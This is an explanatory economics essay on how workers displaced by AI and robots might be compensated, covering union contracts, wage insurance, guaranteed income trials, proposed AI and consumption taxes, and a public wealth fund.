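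A job can provide purpose, company and standing as well as money. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), a Brookings Institution paper, asks whether losing work would also make people's lives less meaningful. If so, replacing all their pay would not fully compensate them.

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, provides recent evidence from a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the data collection. He sorted workers by what they mainly valued in their jobs:

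- 33% valued the work itself, including learning and a sense of purpose.
- 26% valued the pay and benefits.
- 23% valued the social contact and sense of belonging.
- 17% valued the recognition and prestige.

He also asked how large a guaranteed income they would need to leave their jobs voluntarily. Most would leave for an income equal to their salary, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. The share who would stay was similar among low (21%), middle (18%) and high earners (22%), and only slightly lower among blue-collar workers (17%) than white-collar workers (21%).

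Many people, though, would leave their jobs for less than their full salary. Among workers who mainly valued pay, the median amount needed was 70% of salary, so half of them would accept the payment in the wage-replacement example. Among those who valued the work itself, the median was 80%. After adjusting for income, occupation and country, the gap shrank to about two percentage points, or five to six when Jacobs took account of people who refused every offer. What people value in their work therefore seems to predict only weakly how much money they would need to leave it.

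These answers may understate the harm of losing a job to a machine. Someone who chooses to leave with a guaranteed income has not been rejected, and can probably count on the money for longer than most benefits last. The question also concerned a person's own job, in a world where most other people still work. TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026) reports a poll of more than 1,000 people from 60 countries, in which 52% preferred a world with guaranteed jobs and 39% one with guaranteed income. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, since people may be happy to stop working themselves but doubt that a government would keep paying everyone, or dislike the idea of a society in which few people work.

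Measuring attachment as a percentage of salary also repeats a problem with wage replacement. Suppose the cleaner and the analyst both refuse 120% of their pay. The cleaner has turned down $6,800 a year more than the job pays and the analyst $24,000, so the analyst's attachment looks about 3.5 times as valuable in dollars even though both gave the same answer.

Some losses may need a remedy other than money. Jacobs found that people who valued their jobs for reasons besides pay were more likely to say they would volunteer or do similar activities if they received a guaranteed income but could no longer do their job. Volunteering might restore a sense of purpose for some of them, but it may not bring back the same colleagues or prestige.

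### Whether the winners could pay, and whether they do

Economists often judge a change by asking whether the people who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. This is called the Kaldor–Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A change can pass the test even if the losers receive no compensation.

In the packing example, the $5 machine passes the test because the warehouse's saving of $19 an hour would cover the $9 that the packer and the government lose. The $20 machine fails because it saves only $4. The warehouse still had reason to buy the $20 machine, so a firm's decision to automate doesn't show that the test has been met.

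A change can also pass while ruining the workers it replaces. When the imaginary town switched to machines for its financial analysis, clients gained $3,540 an hour. If the sixty analysts had no other use for their time, they would together lose $3,600 an hour, and the change would narrowly fail. But if each analyst's time were worth $2 an hour in some other use, their losses would fall to $3,480, or $58 each, and the change would pass.

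Calling such a change an improvement requires comparing one person's dollars with another's. Suppose a robot saves wealthy clients $10 and costs a cleaner $9, and the clients are 3.5 times as rich as the cleaner. On the British Treasury's assumption, the clients' $10 gain is worth as much as a $2.86 gain to the cleaner, so the change does more harm than good. If the clients actually pay the cleaner $9, the comparison is unnecessary, because the change then meets the stricter standard of a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

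Hicks replied that if a society keeps making changes that pass the test, most people should eventually come out ahead, because someone who loses from one change gains from many others. A cleaner who loses a job to a robot can still benefit from cheaper food and better medicine. But his argument depends on the losses falling on different people each time. Acemoglu and Restrepo's American data suggest otherwise, since the losses were concentrated in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale.

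The test also leaves out the cost of raising money for compensation through taxes, which discourage some of the activity they fall on. If each dollar of compensation costs taxpayers $1.30, paying back the $9 of losses costs $11.70. The $5 machine's saving of $19 would still cover that, but a $14 machine's saving of $10 would not, even though both machines pass the test.

A government also can't easily tell how much each person has lost. A packer who could earn $15 elsewhere has an incentive to say $10, and Jacobs's survey suggests that people with the same pay can differ greatly in how much they would miss their work. A payment of 120% of salary would be more than most people need but still too little for one worker in five.

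## Compensation schemes tried and proposed

It is hard to measure what each worker loses to a machine, so compensation schemes usually tie payments to something simpler, such as a performer's standard fee or the gap between an old wage and a new one. That choice affects who gets paid, and a scheme that works for actors or dockers may offer very little to a hospital cleaner who is neither unionised nor famous.

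### Charging a performer's fee for a machine

SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and other performers, has negotiated payments for the use of digital replicas, which imitate a particular performer, and synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that nobody would recognise as a particular real person.

The union's 2025 contract for commercials covers both replicas and synthetic performers (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025, *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age*). A producer who uses a replica in place of a performer must pay that performer 1.5 times the standard session fee for each commercial, plus the usual fees for showing it. If a synthetic performer appears alongside at least one human in a principal role, the producer also owes 1.5 session fees, plus contributions to pension and health plans. If every performer is synthetic, the producer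 and the union negotiate the contribution, which could be zero.

Under the SAG-AFTRA commercials contract, the fee for a replica goes to the person it imitates. A synthetic performer imitates nobody in particular, so the fee for using one goes to the union's pension and health funds (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, 2025, *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect*).

With a hypothetical session fee of $1,000 and the contract's standard contribution rate of 23.5%, a human performer costs the producer $1,235. A synthetic performer costs $1,500 plus $352.50 in contributions, or $1,852.50, excluding software. The producer might still save money by not needing a studio or a film crew.

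The union wanted something similar for film and television, which became known as the "Tilly tax" after the AI actress Tilly Norwood. *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) describes it as a fee that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a real one. The A.V. Club reports that the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, predicted that at equal cost producers are "going to choose a human every time". If he is right, the fee would protect jobs but raise no money for actors who had already lost work.

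A fee equal to an actor's full pay is also higher than needed to correct the producer's incentives. Suppose an actor earns $1,000 a day and could earn $200 elsewhere, and a synthetic performer costs $100. The fee raises the cost of the synthetic performer to $1,100, so the producer hires the actor, even though using the synthetic performer would take only $100 of resources and free the actor for work worth $200. A fee of $800, equal to the actor's rent (the difference between the actor's pay and what the actor could earn elsewhere), would bring the cost to $900, and the producer would make the better choice by using the synthetic performer.

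The studios refused the Tilly tax. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* cites two studio sources who said they would not agree to payments for a practice that was still hypothetical. Under the 2026 agreement, producers instead declare that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the producer must show that value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. The producer must also notify the union and bargain. If the producer breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages, which may exceed what a human would have earned in the role.

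The two sides left "significant additional value" undefined. The threat of large damages could therefore deter producers more than the Tilly tax would have, or an arbitrator could accept a weak justification and leave the union with little. Crabtree-Ireland expects the uncertainty to deter studios, and told TheWrap that each case would take about a month to resolve, a delay that is itself a problem for a production on a schedule. But an actor who loses a role to a synthetic performer is not guaranteed any payment. Members approved the agreement with 91.4% of the vote on a turnout of 19.3%, Screen Daily reports, and it runs until June 2030.

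The agreement does set a minimum price for some replicas. If a producer uses a replica that someone else created, such as one the performer already had, the producer must pay the performer at least the standard day rate, plus residuals (payments for later reuse) wherever a live performance would earn them. But a studio that sells performances to an outside company to train a public AI system doesn't have to pay performers. It only has to tell the union and, if asked, meet to discuss payment.

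A robot that learns from a thousand cleaners is more like a synthetic performer than a replica, because nobody could recognise one cleaner's movements in it. A payment into a shared fund would suit that case better than individual licences. But the cleaners would need a body that can demand the payment, such as a union, and only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to one.

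### Paying for recordings of physical work

Developers do pay people to demonstrate physical tasks. In 2024 Tesla advertised for workers to wear motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets while performing movements for its Optimus robot to learn, at $25.25 to $48 an hour. Even the lowest rate is well above the cleaner's $17.

However, the pay is for hours of recording and doesn't depend on what the robot later earns or whose job it takes. Suppose the cleaner spends 500 hours making recordings at $25.25 an hour instead of cleaning. The cleaner earns an extra $4,125, about six weeks of normal wages. If the robot then puts the cleaner out of work for a year, that extra pay covers only a small part of the loss.

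An actor with a replica is in a better position than the people making recordings, because each new commercial brings the actor another fee. To get similar terms, those people would need a way to withhold their recordings collectively.

### Trading work rules for a fund

In 1960, dockers on the American West Coast had collective power through their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU). Its rules limited the size of loads, set the number of men in a gang and required dockers to handle some cargo more than once. The rules protected jobs but stopped employers from benefiting fully from new machinery.

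In the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA) *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the union gave up many of these rules but kept protections for safety and against excessive workloads. In exchange, the PMA, which represents the employers, agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million.

Part of the fund guaranteed each man pay for a minimum number of hours a week if mechanisation reduced the available work. The rest was for other benefits, and the agreement provided for compulsory early retirement under joint control. The terms also limited what employers could owe:

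- The guarantee did not cover work lost because of an economic downturn.
- If the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would fall in proportion.
- If the union broke the agreement or stopped work in violation of it, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, which was roughly one day's share of their annual payment.

Employers therefore paid the dockers a fixed $5 million a year for giving up the rules, not a percentage of the savings. Employers kept anything the machines saved beyond that, but still owed the full amount if the machines saved less. Cargo grew during the 1960s, so the dockers had little need for the hours guarantee.

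The fund covered only men who were fully registered at the time. Casual workers, who had the least secure jobs on the docks, had no claim on it, and neither did anyone who might have become a docker later if employers had kept hiring.

The two sides made a similar trade in 2008. PMA says the union agreed to let employers automate terminals in return for substantial benefits, and that the current contract includes a pay guarantee and training. It also cites a study in which paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. The automated terminals may have taken cargo from the others, so the study doesn't show that automation created work overall.

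Full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to PMA's *Contract Highlights*. PMA is an employers' association with reason to emphasise how well its workers are paid, and the average leaves out casual and part-time workers. Even so, the dockers' experience is strong evidence that people in physical jobs can obtain a large share of the gains from machinery. Their advantage was that they could close the ports. Office cleaners have less leverage because a cleaning company can often replace strikers within days, and its customers can hire another company.

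### A share of the gains in car factories

In June 2026, the United Auto Workers (UAW), the American car workers' union, made the broader demand that workers share in the productivity gains from AI and robotics. Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* reports that the union's president, Shawn Fain, named both technologies as growing threats to factory jobs. General Motors had recently installed about 50 robots that work alongside people at a Detroit plant where it had laid off more than 1,000 workers. Carmakers reply that they need automation to compete, especially with Chinese manufacturers, and that competitive factories protect jobs.

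The demand as reported specifies neither a percentage nor who would get the money. The choice of recipients matters a great deal to people who lose their jobs. Suppose machines replace 200 of a plant's 1,200 workers and save $10 million a year after all costs, and the company agrees to give workers half. That $5 million a year would come to $5,000 each for the 1,000 workers who remain, or $25,000 each for the 200 who left. A union that negotiates through the pay scale will tend to get the money for those who remain, because the others are no longer on the payroll.

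The dockers' agreement partly avoided this problem by protecting everyone already registered and letting the workforce shrink as men retired. Car companies that lay off workers in large groups would need to make them separate payments.

Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue in the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* that unions have already won protections against displacement and that Congress should strengthen collective bargaining. That would help more low-paid workers make demands like the UAW's, but it would do less for workers whose employer has little to share. A cleaning company that keeps $18 an hour from its first cleaner and nothing from its fourth can't offer all four the terms that a port operator can.

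### Insuring part of a lost wage

Wage insurance is a government payment to people who lose a job and find another that pays less. It doesn't require a union. Until 2022 the United States offered it to older workers who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) studied the version that began in 2009.

The programme paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, with a maximum of $10,000 in total. Workers had to be at least 50 when they started the new job, and the job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 a year received $5,000 a year.

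The subsidy makes a job at $40,000 feel like one at $45,000, so people have more reason to look for work and accept an offer. But they may accept a poor job too quickly and still be in it, on low pay, when the subsidy ends.

To find out which effect was larger, Hyman and colleagues used records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared people who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with those who lost them just after. Disability benefit rules also change at 50, and those benefits can draw people out of work, so the researchers measured the same difference among workers the government had rejected for the trade programme and subtracted it from the first.

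Workers who could claim wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than people just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people accepted lower wages, but the subsidy didn't lead more people to change industry.

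The programme more than paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits. That result might not hold if AI replaced a large share of the workforce. Fewer than 0.3% of new unemployment claimants were eligible, so they could return to work faster without noticeably affecting anyone else. If millions of people had the same subsidy and competed for the same vacancies, some would get jobs sooner only by taking them from others.

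Details of the rules also seem to matter. A Canadian trial offered a more generous 75% of the lost pay, but only if people found a full-time job within 26 weeks, which few did. In Germany, workers had to apply before they started the new job, and participation stayed low even after researchers told people about the scheme.

If an AI version covered only people whom AI had replaced, it would also be difficult to establish who qualified. Officials in the trade programme had legal powers to demand company records, but still needed a lot of judgement to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. Covering everyone who loses a job would avoid this problem but would cost more at first.

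Wage insurance also covers only a small part of a lasting loss. If a 50-year-old earns $10,000 a year less until they retire at 65, they lose $150,000 and get back $10,000. For cleaners, unemployment may do more damage than a lower wage, since a wage of $17 an hour can't fall much. The programme helps with unemployment only by encouraging them to find work sooner.

### Payments that ignore the old wage

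A government can pay people to return to work without basing the payment on their previous earnings. Several American experiments offered a fixed bonus to people who found a job quickly and kept it. Hyman and colleagues report that the bonuses were about a tenth the size of the average wage insurance payment and raised employment by much less than wage insurance did.

Canada's Self Sufficiency Project paid people half the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark if they found full-time work within a year. Its effects were similar to those of American wage insurance, and it also paid for itself. Because the benchmark did not depend on previous earnings, the payment was largest for people whose new jobs paid least.

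Guaranteed income goes to people whether or not they work. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues report a trial that gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group $50 a month. The larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour force by about 2 percentage points and working time by a little over an hour a week. As a result, recipients' income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower, far less than the $12,000 a year they received.

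The effect was modest, but the trial wasn't designed to study people who had lost their jobs to machines. Recipients also knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to stay in work.

Suppose the cleaner on $34,000 a year and the analyst on $120,000 both lose their jobs and are old enough to qualify for wage insurance. The cleaner finds a job at $28,000 and the analyst finds one at $48,000. The table compares what they would receive over two years under three schemes, using an invented benchmark of $50,000 for the second scheme.

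| | Cleaner | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Pay lost over two years | $12,000 | $144,000 |
| American wage insurance | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Half the gap to the benchmark | $22,000 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 a month | $24,000 | $24,000 |

Wage insurance replaces half of the cleaner's loss and about 7% of the analyst's. Without the $10,000 cap, the analyst would get $72,000. The benchmark scheme gives the cleaner more than the lost pay, which is hard to defend as compensation for a loss but makes sense if the aim is to raise low incomes. If neither finds another job, only the monthly payment gives them anything, so it is the most useful of the three for someone who can no longer do heavy work because of a bad back.

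### Taxing AI to pay for it

A House bill introduced in August 2026 would tax large AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs. The tax rate would rise automatically with unemployment, and the jobs would be in areas such as construction, child care and care for older people (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz has been working on a tax on AI companies' revenue. The money would pay for retraining, living costs and health benefits, and would subsidise state and local governments that hire displaced workers.

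Public jobs in care and construction would suit many people who already do physical work. These jobs could also help people who are still employed, because private employers would have to compete with the government for staff. But if the public jobs paid poorly and displaced office workers took private care jobs instead, care workers' pay could fall.

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) opposes most taxes on the machines themselves, at least for now. It argues that a tax on robots or compute would discourage investment that makes the economy more productive, and compares such a tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Anton Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, though the company had no say in the analysis.

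They would rather tax what people buy. One example is a token tax, which is a charge on the text or images that an AI system generates. They would apply it to consumers' use of chatbots but not to AI that businesses use to make other products. If businesses paid it too, the tax would become part of the price of their products, and other firms that bought those products would pass it on again.

This exemption is awkward for compensation because an employer that replaces the analyst with AI is a business user and would pay no token tax, while someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe would pay it.

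Korinek and Lockwood's main proposal is a broader tax on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that a constant consumption tax at rate τ has the same effect as taxing wages and existing wealth at the rate

τ / (1 + τ)

With a 25% consumption tax, someone with $100 can buy $80 of goods and pay $20 in tax. That is a 20% tax on the $100, whether it came from a job or from shares the person already owned. If machines take over much of the work, a tax on wages will raise less, but the owners of the machines will still pay the consumption tax when they spend.

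A consumption tax can leave poor people better off if the government returns the revenue in equal payments, although such taxes are usually criticised as hardest on the poor, who spend most of what they earn. Suppose a cleaner buys $30,000 of goods a year, an analyst $80,000 and the owner of a robot company $400,000. A 10% tax raises $51,000. If each of them gets an equal $17,000 back, the cleaner gains $14,000, the analyst gains $9,000 and the owner loses $23,000. If the government spends the money on something else, the cleaner pays $3,000 more.

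The House sponsors of a direct tax on AI argue in Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that it would help cancel out a tax break companies get for automating jobs. If the tax system already favours machines, as Acemoglu and colleagues found, a tax on AI could remove a distortion instead of adding one. But taxing AI companies' revenue is a blunt way to do this, because the tax also falls on AI that helps people do their jobs.

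Korinek himself has argued, with the economist Joseph Stiglitz, for taxing technology that replaces workers. When redistributing income afterwards is costly, such a tax can be worthwhile because it encourages firms to develop tools that make workers more productive. They find that the tax stops being effective once machines have made labour worth very little. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. A robot tax makes most sense while companies can still choose between replacing people and helping them, which is also when Korinek and Lockwood worry most about discouraging investment.

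They accept taxes on robots and compute in a more distant future, in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest most of what they produce, leaving little human spending to tax. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on the capital these systems hold equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4%. A higher tax would give people more now but leave less capital to grow for later.

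A public wealth fund could collect some of the gains from AI without a tax on machines. The government would buy shares in AI companies and pay the returns to the public. The fund would earn modest returns if AI mattered less than expected. If AI transformed the economy, the payments would probably grow as people needed them more. A cleaner would get the same amount as an analyst and wouldn't have to prove that a machine had taken their job.

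Such a fund would be difficult to build because it would have to be so large. If it paid out 4% of its value each year, it would need $300,000 for every adult to provide $1,000 a month, or roughly $80 trillion for about 265 million American adults. To give everyone the cleaner's old income of $34,000 a year, it would need $850,000 per adult. It could reach that size only if the companies it owned became enormously valuable, and cleaners who lost their jobs before then would need money from somewhere else.
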